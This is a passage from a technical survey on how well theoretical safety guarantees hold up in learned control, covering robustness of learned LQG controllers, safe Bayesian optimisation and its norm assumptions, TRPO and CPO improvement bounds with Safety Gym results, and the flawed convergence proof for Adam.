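The learned policy came within 8.3% of the optimal cost, but an actuator 1.1% stronger than the simulated one would destabilise it. Its margins are slightly wider than the optimal controller's, and a longer search that converged to the optimum would have lost that advantage.

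Venkataraman and Seiler computed the cost and its gradient exactly, from equations that use the plant's matrices, whereas a typical reinforcement-learning program would estimate both from many noisy runs. Sampling error therefore can't have caused the poor margins, which must come from the objective. But the experiment can't show how much data a real learner would need. Drawing the starting values from a region centred close to the known optimum also made the search easier.

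As with Doyle's plant, learning can produce fragile controllers for a simplified flexible aircraft, which has a slow rigid motion and a lightly damped vibration ten times as fast. Here the policy was too simple to represent the optimal controller. In 25 searches the cost ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0085, compared with an optimum of 0.0072. Venkataraman and Seiler measured robustness by the *disk margin*, a number m such that the loop tolerates gain errors by a factor between 1/m and m, and certain combinations of gain and phase error. It ranged from 1.013 to 1.31, so some policies could tolerate a gain error of about 30% and others barely 1%, although their costs were similar. Comparing the policies only by reward in the simulator would have given little reason to prefer the robust ones.

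With margins this small, a policy trained on one robot may be unstable on another from the same production line, or on the same robot after some wear.

### Random perturbations in training

More process noise in training would only have made the margins smaller, as Doyle had noted, so Venkataraman and Seiler varied the plant instead. In each training run they multiplied the policy's command by 1 + δ, with δ drawn at random between −b and b, and they averaged the cost over both these draws and the noise. For a plant with several inputs, the method uses a separate random factor for each.

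This changes which policy is optimal. In ordinary training, a policy that becomes unstable when the actuator is 1% too strong is not penalized, because the actuator gain is always exactly 1. If b is 0.1, many training runs have an actuator more than 1% too strong, and the state grows without limit in those runs. If the average covered infinitely long runs and every gain in the range, any policy with a finite cost would have to be stable for almost all gains between 0.9 and 1.1. In effect, b specifies the set of models that a robust designer would write down.

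Venkataraman and Seiler tried values of b from 0 to 0.4 and repeated each search 20 times on Doyle's example and 25 times on the aircraft. In both examples, larger perturbations generally gave larger disk margins and a higher LQG cost on the unperturbed plant. As in loop transfer recovery, the engineer gives up some performance for margin, but this method needs no model of the plant. Reducing the weight on the state can have the same effect on Doyle's plant, but this is harder to do in complex problems, where the link between reward and robustness can be counterintuitive.

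The evidence is limited to two small simulated plants. A training program draws only finitely many values of δ, so b is not itself a guaranteed margin. It also perturbs only the input gain. To guard against an unmodelled delay or a leak between channels, a designer would have to add those errors to the training or check the margins afterwards.

### A lower bound for every learner

When one algorithm performs poorly, it is still unclear whether a better one would succeed. Lee and colleagues partly answered this question for LQG with a lower bound that applies to every method of computing a linear controller from a fixed dataset, including methods that never fit a model.

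With one unknown parameter, the bound depends on two numbers. The curvature H measures how steeply the cost rises when the engineer designs for a slightly wrong parameter, so that an error e costs about ½He². The *Fisher information* F measures how precisely one experiment determines the parameter. After N experiments, the mean squared error of a good estimate is about 1/(NF). Certainty equivalence therefore has an expected excess cost of about H/(2NF) when data are plentiful. Lee and colleagues proved that no method can do better than

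H/(4NF)

on every plant in a small neighbourhood of the true one, once N is large enough. Apart from the constant, certainty equivalence is therefore as efficient as any method can be in the long run. The theorem considers only controllers that already stabilise the nominal plant, so it limits performance and does not give the probability that a learned controller is unstable.

In their version of Doyle's example, the matrix A has rows (2, 1) and (0, 2), a sensor measures only the first state, and the actuator has an unknown strength θ, whose true value is 1. The intensity of the sensor noise and the weight on control effort both equal σ. As σ shrinks, the curvature grows as 2,048σ^(−3/2), while the information from a fixed experiment approaches a constant. Reducing σ by a factor of 100 therefore requires 1,000 times as much data for the same excess cost. The optimal cost hardly changes and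 approaches 29.

A more accurate sensor makes this controller harder to learn, because precise measurements and a low penalty on control effort produce the same high gains that made Doyle's original design fragile. At σ = 0.01 the curvature is about 2 million, and an actuator 0.2% stronger than its estimate makes the loop unstable. If the controller can measure both states, the curvature grows only as 9/√σ, which is 90 at the same σ, so most of the difficulty comes from measuring only part of the state. The difficulty also arises in a stable variant of the plant, where the curvature grows at the same rate but from a much smaller base.

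Lee and colleagues call this example contrived, and the engineer can avoid the problem by designing for fictitious noise or choosing another objective. The problem is harder to avoid in their *non-minimum-phase* example, a plant that can first move the wrong way. Like the inverted pendulum on a cart, this plant has a zero close to its modes. The zero is at 1 + ξ per step and both modes are at 1, so when ξ is small, the sensor detects almost none of the plant's behaviour. Under the scaling laws, reducing ξ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the optimal cost by about 1,000 and the excess cost from learning by about 10,000. The engineer then needs about ten times as much data to keep the same ratio of excess cost to optimal cost. The remedy is again to use a different sensor.

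The choice of experiment also matters. In a third example, as a sensor parameter s increases, the curvature grows as 86s and the information from running the optimal controller falls as 18.6/s², so the excess cost grows as s³. Strong random probing, with a standard deviation of 100, increases the information about 950 times, but it still falls as 1/s². In some plants, data from a nearly optimal controller contain no information about a parameter that matters for control, a problem related to the one that causes bursting in adaptive systems.

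### Errors that more data cannot remove

All of these excess costs shrink as data accumulate because the true plant is among the models the learner can fit. If the true plant is not among them, the learner converges to the best available model, which can still have errors that the controller is sensitive to.

Lee and colleagues demonstrate this with their version of Doyle's plant. The actuator's effect on the second state is 1, but the engineer assumes it is 1 + ε and estimates only the effect on the first state. With unlimited data, that estimate becomes exact and the assumed number is the model's only error, but the excess cost remains of order ε²H. Because H grows without limit as σ shrinks, even a tiny fixed ε can make the excess cost arbitrarily large.

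The error can also make the loop unstable. At σ = 0.01, this happens if the engineer assumes an effect 0.2% weaker than the true one, however many experiments the engineer runs. The usual confidence intervals would not reveal the problem, because they describe uncertainty in the number the engineer estimated, not in the one the engineer assumed. An ordinary gain margin would easily cover an error of this size, but the engineer has to specify that margin in the design or in training.

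## Safe Bayesian optimisation and the constant it assumes

The guarantees for learned LQR controllers cover the finished controller but not the experiments that supplied the data. Those experiments can do harm. A quadrotor with the wrong gains may crash on its first flight, and a patient with an implanted nerve stimulator feels every setting the doctor tries. *Safe Bayesian optimisation* is a family of methods for finding a good setting by trial without ever trying an unsafe one. These methods choose which policy to run next, whereas safety filters override individual actions of a policy that is already running.

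*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known of these methods. An unknown function f gives the performance f(x) of each setting x, and each trial returns f(x) plus measurement noise. The algorithm looks for a setting with high performance, but every setting it tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is a safety threshold. A trial of one setting reveals something about others only if similar settings perform similarly, so the method needs an assumption about how quickly performance can change from one setting to another.

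### Gaussian process regression

Gaussian process regression estimates a whole function from a few measurements and gives an uncertainty for every estimate. The engineer first chooses a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the performance of two settings should be related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the settings and ℓ is a *length scale* that the engineer picks. The kernel and the measurements together determine a posterior mean μ(x), the best estimate of f(x), and a posterior standard deviation σ(x), which is large where there are few measurements.

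Suppose the estimate is 0 and the standard deviation is 1 at every setting before the first trial. A noise-free trial gives a performance of 2. A tenth of a length scale from the tried setting, the estimate becomes 1.99 and the standard deviation 0.10. One length scale away, the estimate is 1.21 and the standard deviation 0.80. Three length scales away, they are 0.02 and 1.00, so the engineer has learned almost nothing about performance there.

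SafeOpt draws a band around the estimate, from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), and treats the lower edge as the worst performance x could have. A larger β therefore makes the algorithm more cautious.

### How SafeOpt enlarges the safe set

The engineer supplies at least one setting known to be safe and a *Lipschitz constant* L, the steepest slope that f can have. Suppose the threshold h is 0, L is 2 per unit, and a dial is known to be safe at 5. After some trials at 5, the lower edge of the band there is 0.8. Performance can fall by at most 2 per unit, so it stays at or above 0 within 0.4 of 5, and the algorithm adds the range from 4.6 to 5.4 to its safe set.

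The algorithm's candidates are the settings in the safe set that might be the best and those whose trial might certify new settings as safe. It tries the candidate with the widest band, updates the regression and repeats. Each update can add settings to the safe set but never removes any.

The theorem of Sui and colleagues assumes that the starting settings are safe, that L is correct, that the noise is bounded and averages zero, and that β is large enough. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the algorithm tries is safe, and after a finite number of trials it finds a setting within a chosen tolerance of the best one it can reach by safe steps. It may never find a better setting beyond an unsafe range.

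The probability in this theorem comes from the measurement noise. The function f is fixed because it describes the one particular robot or patient for which the guarantee is meant to hold.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on existing data, not in live trials. They used film ratings and recordings of 351 electrical stimulations, with 126 electrode configurations, in rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt very rarely chose an unsafe option, while a standard algorithm without the safety rule quickly did.

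### The norm inside the band

A valid β depends on a number B, an upper bound on the *norm* of f in the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. This space contains sums of scaled copies of the kernel centred at different settings, and the limits of these sums. The norm measures roughly how wiggly a function is relative to the kernel. With the squared exponential kernel, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over one length scale has a norm of at least 2.25, and one that falls as far over a tenth of a length scale has a norm of at least 20.

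With B as the bound on the norm, the original theorem sets

β² = 2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ),

where t is the number of the trial and γ measures how much t trials can reveal about the function. Even if γ is only 1, this gives β ≈ 363 at the twentieth trial with δ = 0.01. A band of 363 standard deviations on each side would normally certify nothing beyond the starting settings, so the guarantee is close to vacuous in practice.

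Later theorems give much narrower bands, in which β is B plus a term that can be computed from the noise level, δ and the settings tried so far. This makes the method usable, but β can't be smaller than B, so the band's width now depends mainly on the norm.

Nobody knows the norm for a real machine. For the usual kernels it is always finite on a finite list of settings, but its size depends on the whole of f, including the parts that nobody has tried. Measurements can only give a lower bound on the norm, since f might have a spike between two measured settings. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews the known formulas for the norm. Some have an intuitive meaning, for example as an energy that penalises rapid variation, but the paper finds no way to turn an engineer's knowledge of a machine into a number. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization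 and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a summary for control engineers, concludes that it is therefore currently impossible to ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice.

### Unsafe trials with a heuristic band

Programmers had avoided the problem by replacing the theorem's β with a heuristic, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used the theorem's β. The theorem's guarantee does not apply to implementations that replace it.

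SafeOpt needs the confidence band to contain one fixed function at every setting and after every trial. A β of 2 looks reasonable because two standard deviations cover about 95% of a normal distribution, but that figure applies to one setting at one time, for a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process.

To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10. For each function they drew 10,000 noisy datasets of 100 points and checked whether the band with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, the band failed for 27% of the datasets, and the failure rate varied very widely between functions.

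They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, with β = 2 and a correct Lipschitz constant. In 2,862 of the runs, it tried at least one unsafe setting. With a valid β computed from the true norm and δ = 0.01, no runs were unsafe. The same formula with an assumed norm of 2.5 produced 1,338 unsafe runs, compared with a nominal limit of about 100.

The results for all 100 functions, with 10,000 runs of 20 trials on each, show the harm from an error in either direction. Final performance is how far, on average, the runs got from the safety threshold towards the function's maximum.

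| Band | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| Norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| Norm assumed to be 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| Norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 77% |

The figure of 2,862 comes from the worst of the 100 functions, and the average is about a seventh of that. But an engineer has only one machine and can't tell beforehand whether it resembles the average function or the worst one. Overestimating the norm doesn't solve the problem. When the assumed norm was twice the true one, two-thirds of runs never started, and almost a third never started even with the correct norm.

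These rates don't estimate how often real robots fail, because the functions are artificial and the same β = 2 would have been much safer with a true norm of 1. But the experiments show that the choice of β decides whether the algorithm is safe. An engineer can't adjust β by trial and error, because that would mean running the unsafe trials the method is supposed to prevent.

### A slope limit instead of a norm

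Fiedler and colleagues first repaired SafeOpt by programming the valid, narrower band, which removes the heuristic but still requires B. Their second repair, *Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization* or LoSBO, removes the norm from the safety argument. The engineer supplies the slope limit L, which SafeOpt already needed, and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After a trial of setting x with measured performance y, the algorithm certifies a new setting x′ at distance d if

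y − E − Ld ≥ h.

The proof is that the true performance at x is at least y − E and can fall by at most Ld between x and x′, so f(x′) ≥ h. If a trial gives 1.0, the noise is at most 0.1, L is 2 and h is 0, every setting within 0.45 of x is safe. This guarantee holds with certainty, whereas SafeOpt's holds only with probability 1 − δ.

The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next. If its band is wrong, the search may be inefficient but remains safe, so engineers can adjust β, the kernel and the length scale freely. On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in 0.02% of runs and reached a final performance of 91%. No theorem guarantees that it will find a good setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly on some unusual functions.

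They computed L from each test function and added 10%, so the experiments can't show what happens when an engineer guesses too low.

### Can an engineer know the slope?

LoSBO requires less knowledge about f. With the squared exponential kernel, a bound B on the norm implies that the slope is at most B/ℓ, so anyone who knows B also knows a Lipschitz constant, but the reverse does not hold. A bound on the slope also has a plain meaning, such as the most that a reactor's temperature can rise per unit of valve opening. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving the bound from physics or detailed simulations.

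Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, however, that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm, and that the bound on the noise is usually unknown too. Estimating the Lipschitz constant from trials is circular, because the constant is needed to choose trials that are safe.

When the settings are controller gains, f is the performance of a whole run, and it can change abruptly near the edge of stability. Suppose a gain determines a factor a that multiplies a deviation at each step. After 1,000 steps, a deviation of 1 becomes a¹⁰⁰⁰, and the engineer considers the run safe if this is at most 1. The slope of the final deviation with respect to a is about 0.04 at a = 0.99 and 1,000 at a = 1. If the engineer measured the slope at 0.99 and multiplied it by 1,000 as a precaution, L would still be too low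 by a factor of about 23. LoSBO could then certify a = 1.01 as safe, even though the deviation would grow to about 21,000.

A simulator would show the steep slope only if it placed the edge of stability correctly, and small errors in a model can shift that edge. A Lipschitz constant is a reasonable assumption for a quantity that changes gradually and that engineers have studied for years, but for the gains of a controller that may become unstable, it can be almost as much of a guess as the norm. It is still the better assumption, because an engineer can judge whether a claimed slope is plausible.

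### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm and estimates it during the search. The algorithm generates random functions that fit the measurements so far, and it can compute their norms exactly because it builds the functions itself. A neural network provides an initial estimate, which the algorithm raises if it is too low compared with the average norm of the random functions. The guarantee assumes that this average, taken over infinitely many random functions, is at least the norm of the true function.

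The method of Tokmak and colleagues in 2025 instead assumes that the norms of the true function and of random functions are independent draws from the same probability distribution. If most of 1,000 random functions have norms below some value, the true function probably does too. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm twice. In a separate example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when it assumed a norm of 1 and missed the optimum when it assumed 25. The new method found the optimum without any unsafe trials. It also stayed safe on six simulated robots and in 30 trials with a real inverted pendulum.

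The proof gives a lower bound on the probability that all trials are safe, and the bound itself holds only with a certain confidence. With the values used in the experiments, the bound is 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%, and the confidence is 99%. This allows a failure probability of up to 11%, far higher than the 1% at which Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt.

The assumption is also hard to defend for a particular machine. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nature fixes the true function and that nobody can sample from nature's distribution. In practice, their random functions impose a prior belief about f. The guarantee then applies to a population of hypothetical machines, and it can hold for that population even if it fails for the real machine. The 200 test functions were generated in much the same way as the random functions, so the test shows that the method works when the assumption roughly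 holds.

In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues dropped the norm. They sample many functions consistent with the data and use the highest and lowest sampled values at each setting as the edges of the band. The engineer describes the possible functions directly and can include ones with sudden jumps, which the usual kernels represent poorly. The algorithm tuned a real pendulum for 20 iterations without an unsafe trial. The guarantee again requires the true function to behave like one more random sample.

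The estimate with the firmest mathematical basis needs the most data. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) measure f on finer and finer grids and record the norm of the smoothest function through the points. This norm rises towards the norm of f at a rate that theory predicts for certain kernels, so they can extrapolate to its limit. In 16 tests with known norms, the version designed to give an upper bound fell below the true norm only once, by 0.00007.

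However, the method used up to 513 points for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. It requires noise-free measurements and the ability to sample anywhere, and the extrapolation from finitely many points remains partly heuristic. An engineer who wants to replace a slow controller with a fast approximation can meet these requirements, since a computer can safely evaluate the slow controller as often as needed, but the method can't be used on a robot whose unsafe settings must not be tried.

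Other recent work still takes the norm as given. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends the method to new kinds of noise but assumes the norm is known. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known bound on the norm of the error in its model of the robot.

### The hardware record of the heuristics

Engineers have nevertheless used SafeOpt with a constant β on real machines, often successfully. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 hardware studies of Bayesian optimisation, not all of them concerned with safety. It lists applications of SafeOpt and its variants to quadrotors, rotating drives, pendulums and walking robots. It reports that most practical applications set β to a constant, which often invalidates the guarantee but may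 still produce usefully cautious behaviour. Such caution is plausible because the algorithm starts from a setting known to work and tries nearby settings first, and many machines respond gradually to small changes in their gains.

The record can't show that unsafe trials are rare, though. Ten tuning runs without an unsafe trial are compatible with a 26% chance of one in the next run. If the true rate were 4% per run, the average for β = 2 in the simulations, a team would still see no unsafe trial in ten runs about two times in three. Stenger and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Wischnewski and others that reported safety violations caused by wrong settings for the Gaussian process, such as its length scale. Many later projects fixed these settings in advance, but it isn't always clear how to choose them for an unknown function.

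How much this matters depends on the consequences of an unsafe trial. If a fall only ends the experiment, Fiedler and colleagues recommend an algorithm that allows some crashes and learns from them, because it can explore more freely and may find a better policy. SafeOpt is meant for cases where a single violation destroys the machine or injures a patient, and a constant β does not guarantee that such a violation won't happen.

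## Deep reinforcement learning and its improvement theorems

While safe Bayesian optimisation usually tunes a handful of controller settings, *deep reinforcement learning* tunes every weight of a neural network, often tens of thousands of them. It lets the policy act, then makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Two well-known algorithms, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), have theorems that bound how much harm a single update can do. TRPO's theorem concerns reward, and CPO's also covers unsafe behaviour. As with SafeOpt, the programs people run differ from the algorithms the proofs cover.

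### The improvement bound of TRPO

A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its *return* is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and 100. The *advantage* of an action is the change in return if the policy takes that action once and then carries on as usual.

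The difference between a new policy's return and the old one's equals the sum of the discounted advantages of the actions the new policy takes, measured relative to the old policy. An algorithm can't compute this sum in advance, because the new policy will visit different states. TRPO therefore averages over the states that the old policy visited. This gives an estimate of the new return, called the *surrogate*, which is accurate for very small policy changes but can be badly wrong for large ones.

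Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on the error:

true return ≥ surrogate − CD, where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. *KL divergence* measures how much two probability distributions differ, and D is its largest value between the old and new policies in any state. For a policy that draws a steering angle from a bell curve, moving the centre of the curve by 0.14 standard deviations gives a divergence of 0.01.

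One of their proofs runs the two policies side by side so that they choose different actions with only a small probability α at each step. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement, so errors arise only from two or more disagreements and are of order α². Each disagreement can fall anywhere within a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which explains the square in the denominator.

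If the new policy is the same as the old one, D is zero and the right-hand side equals the old return. An algorithm that picks the policy with the largest right-hand side therefore gets a value at least as high as the old return. The true return can't be lower than that value, so it never falls from one update to the next. This guarantee is weaker than the convergence theorem for policy gradient on LQR, since a policy that never gets worse can still stop at a poor solution.

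### What the constants leave

With γ = 0.99, C is 4 × 0.99/0.0001, or 39,600ε. Schulman and colleagues let the average divergence reach 0.01 in their experiments. The largest divergence in any state is at least the average, so when an update reaches that limit, the theorem subtracts at least 396ε from the surrogate gain, which is at most about 14ε for such a step. The theorem therefore cannot rule out a fall in return of about 380ε. If any action in any state has an advantage of 1, this is more than the whole range of possible returns, and the bound is vacuous.

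The theorem can guarantee an improvement only if D is below about 0.000013, nearly 800 times smaller than the 0.01 used in practice. Each update could then move the centre of the bell curve by only 0.005 standard deviations. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the theoretical coefficient leads to "prohibitively small steps".

CPO adds a cost to the problem, for example 1 for every step in an unsafe state, and a limit *d* on the expected discounted total. Each update maximises the surrogate for reward while keeping a similar surrogate for cost at or below *d* and the average divergence at or below δ. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that the true cost after such an update is at most

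d + √(2δ) γε_C/(1 − γ)².

This ε_C averages the cost advantage over the new policy's actions in each state, then takes the largest absolute value over all states, so it is a different kind of quantity from TRPO's ε. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted overshoot is about 1,400ε_C. The discounted cost can't exceed 100 in this example, so the bound rules out nothing unless ε_C is below 0.07. The CPO experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the overshoot to about 5,600ε_C against a maximum cost of 200.

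Because of the averaging, ε_C shrinks as the two policies become more alike. If the divergence were at most 0.01 in every state, the overshoot would be at most 198 times the largest cost advantage of any single action. Even then, the bound would be vacuous if one wrong action in any state led to more than half an unsafe step on average. But CPO limits only the average divergence, so the policy can change completely in a state it rarely visits, and an accident may well begin there.

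Achiam and colleagues promise "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" in their abstract, but later claim that the method guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training. The theorem supports only the weaker claim, and at these settings "near" has no useful meaning.

The theorem also leaves a specification gap because it limits an average. If the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run, a policy could meet it by being completely safe in 97.5% of runs and unsafe at every step of the rest. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) accept such limits for wear or battery use but argue that they don't match the goal when any violation is a catastrophe.

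### What the programs compute

Schulman and colleagues listed three ways TRPO departs from their theory. It replaces the penalty CD with a fixed cap on divergence, caps the average divergence because the maximum is hard to compute, and estimates advantages from samples although the proof assumes exact values. CPO inherits these departures and also replaces its cost constraint with a linear approximation. If an update still breaks the cost limit, the next one may have to ignore reward and only reduce cost.

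Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018, *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*) measured how good the estimates are in TRPO and its simpler, widely used successor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), using simulated walking robots. Standard programs estimate each update's direction from about 2,000 samples. On a humanoid robot, these estimates had a poor, and sometimes zero or negative, correlation with a reference computed from ten million samples. On another robot, the network that predicts returns, which the advantage estimates rely on, was off by about 50%.

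Later in training, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With several orders of magnitude more samples, TRPO's surrogate followed the true reward much more closely, so much of its earlier mismatch came from sampling error. PPO's surrogate remained misleading even with the extra samples. The policies still improved over training, but the theorems can't explain why, because they don't cover updates computed from such poor estimates.

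PPO is meant to keep each new policy close to the old one by *clipping*. Once the new policy makes an action, say, 20% more likely than the old one did, raising its probability further no longer increases the objective. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that clipping doesn't keep the policy within this limit. The two policies are identical at the start of every update, so clipping has no effect on the first step, which can go far past the limit. In their experiments, the largest probability ratios consistently exceeded the limit, although the average divergence stayed small.

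They also found nine features in the standard PPO program that its paper barely mentions or leaves out, such as rescaling rewards, normalising observations and shrinking the learning rate over time. They then trained both algorithms with and without such features:

| Average reward | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
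| TRPO with the extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The features raised TRPO's reward by 259, 423 and 444. With the features in both programs, PPO beat TRPO by 242 and 47 on two robots and lost by 224 on the third. PPO with extra features but no clipping did better on all three robots than PPO with clipping alone. These experiments measured reward, not safety, but they show that the performance of a "theoretically justified" algorithm can come largely from code that the theory does not cover.

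### CPO on Safety Gym

In the 2017 experiments CPO kept a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid approximately within their cost limits. Achiam and colleagues compared it with a *Lagrangian* method, which subtracts a penalty ν for each unit of cost and adjusts ν after every update:

ν ← max(0, ν + α(cost − d)),

where α is a learning rate. The penalty grows while the cost is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. Nothing guarantees that the policies met during training respect the limit, and in these tests the cost did overshoot and spike.

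Two years later Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, obtained the opposite result. They built Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without entering hazardous areas or hitting obstacles. Every run had 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. The table averages over 18 tasks, with every figure relative to PPO, which ignores cost:

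| | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO exceeded the limit on nearly all the tasks, and on a four-legged robot it did so by slightly more than PPO. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors in CPO and wrote that their finding contradicts the 2017 paper. Joshua Achiam, one of Ray's coauthors, was also the lead author of the 2017 paper, so the comparison is unlikely to reflect hostility to CPO.

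The test has weaknesses. The team trained each algorithm only three times per task and tuned the settings by hand. They also left out the learned predictor of unsafe states that had helped CPO stay within its limits in 2017. The Lagrangian methods kept their costs low partly by doing little. On the four-legged robot they earned at most about 5% of PPO's reward, so they had hardly learned the task. Still, CPO was the only algorithm in the test with a theorem about its cost after each update, and it was the worst of the three constrained algorithms at keeping to the limit.

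### Results from 2025 and 2026

CPO's record on these tasks has not improved much. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that on four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, CPO's cost stayed close to or above the limit for long periods. The Lagrangian methods in the same study also exceeded it.

Wagner and colleagues found a different problem with CPO when the limit is zero. It often reaches low cost but earns little reward, and they traced this to the idealised algorithm. In their example, a robot must pass through a second state to earn a reward, and one of the two actions there is unsafe. The best policy enters that state and takes the safe action. While the policy is still unsafe, CPO changes it in whatever way reduces cost fastest, and entering the second state less often always reduces cost. If the robot initially enters half the time, it can never earn more than half of the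 best possible reward, even with exact calculations. A guarantee about cost can therefore hold while the policy becomes almost useless.

Lagrangian methods have been easier to fix, partly with ideas from control engineering. The update for ν adds up past errors, so it responds late, and the cost can swing above and below the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop and adds a controller that estimates and cancels disturbances, which reduced the oscillation in simulation. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different penalty rule, and its method met the limits on average cost in all six settings tested.

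Some newer methods perform well in simulation. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of episodes violated the constraint on two Safety Gymnasium tasks, one with a wheeled robot and one with a four-legged robot, with rewards close to those of the best rival method. On a racing-car task, the method traded reward for fewer violations. The method comes with an improvement theorem, but the theorem does not guarantee the 0.5% figure, which was measured in simulated runs.

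Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, trained seven safe-learning algorithms on eight simulated tasks, with 500 million steps per run and normally ten runs of each. No algorithm was best across the tasks, and learning safely from camera images remains largely unsolved. They tested a close relative of CPO but not CPO itself, and again counted a policy as safe if its average cost was below 25.

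### Adam's faulty convergence proof

An algorithm can also work well after its proof is found to be wrong. Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2015) adjusts the weights of a neural network during training. It divides each gradient by the square root of *v*, a running average of recent squared gradients, so that weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable speed. The original paper included a proof that Adam's average loss approaches that of the best fixed weights on convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global minimum.

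*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first presented in 2018) showed that the original convergence proof for Adam was wrong. The proof assumed that the effective learning rate never increases. Adam's effective learning rate can increase because *v*, the running average of squared gradients, falls as a large gradient fades from the average.

The counterexample has one weight *x* between −1 and 1. Every third step the gradient is a large number C, and on the other two steps it is −1. With C = 3, the gradients sum to 1 over three steps, so the best value is −1, and ordinary gradient descent moves towards it. Suppose Adam's memory is short enough that each new gradient makes up 90% of *v*. The large gradient then inflates *v*, which shrinks that gradient's own step, so *x* moves only 1.05 units in the right direction. The two small gradients move it 0.76 and 0.97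 units in the wrong direction. Adam therefore moves *x* a net 0.68 units in the wrong direction every three steps and ends at +1, the worst value.

Practitioners normally use a much longer memory, which avoids this failure. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings in the usual range, Adam fails on some convex problem. They proposed a variant, AMSGrad, that keeps the largest *v* so far. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, then found an error in AMSGrad's proof and offered repairs. According to the review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), other researchers later proposed a fix to Adam's proof without changing the algorithm. Since the counterexample still stands, any correct version of the proof must use stronger assumptions or reach a weaker conclusion than the original.

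Researchers kept using Adam despite this. Tran and Le still called it popular in 2019, and the PPO program that Engstrom and colleagues studied in 2020 relied on it. This was reasonable because when Adam fails, the loss stops falling, an engineer notices, and the team loses some computing time. Its users also had evidence from thousands of successful training runs and had probably never relied on the proof. A good record is much weaker evidence against rare or catastrophic failures.

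### Whether the theorems guide design

Defenders of such theorems can concede that the constants are useless and still argue that designers can learn from the formulas what to control. TRPO's bound, for example, suggests limiting how far the policy's behaviour moves, and Schulman and colleagues found that a fixed cap on divergence produced hopping and walking where an older method with a fixed penalty could not. In theory, the cap should apply to the largest divergence rather than the average. On the one problem small enough to test this, capping the largest divergence worked about as well as capping the average, though learning was somewhat slower.

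Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning still start from this bound, and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to unify several of their algorithms. These researchers usually set γ to 1, which makes the original constant infinite. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the theory then permits no change to the policy. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a replacement that uses the response length instead of 1/(1 − γ).

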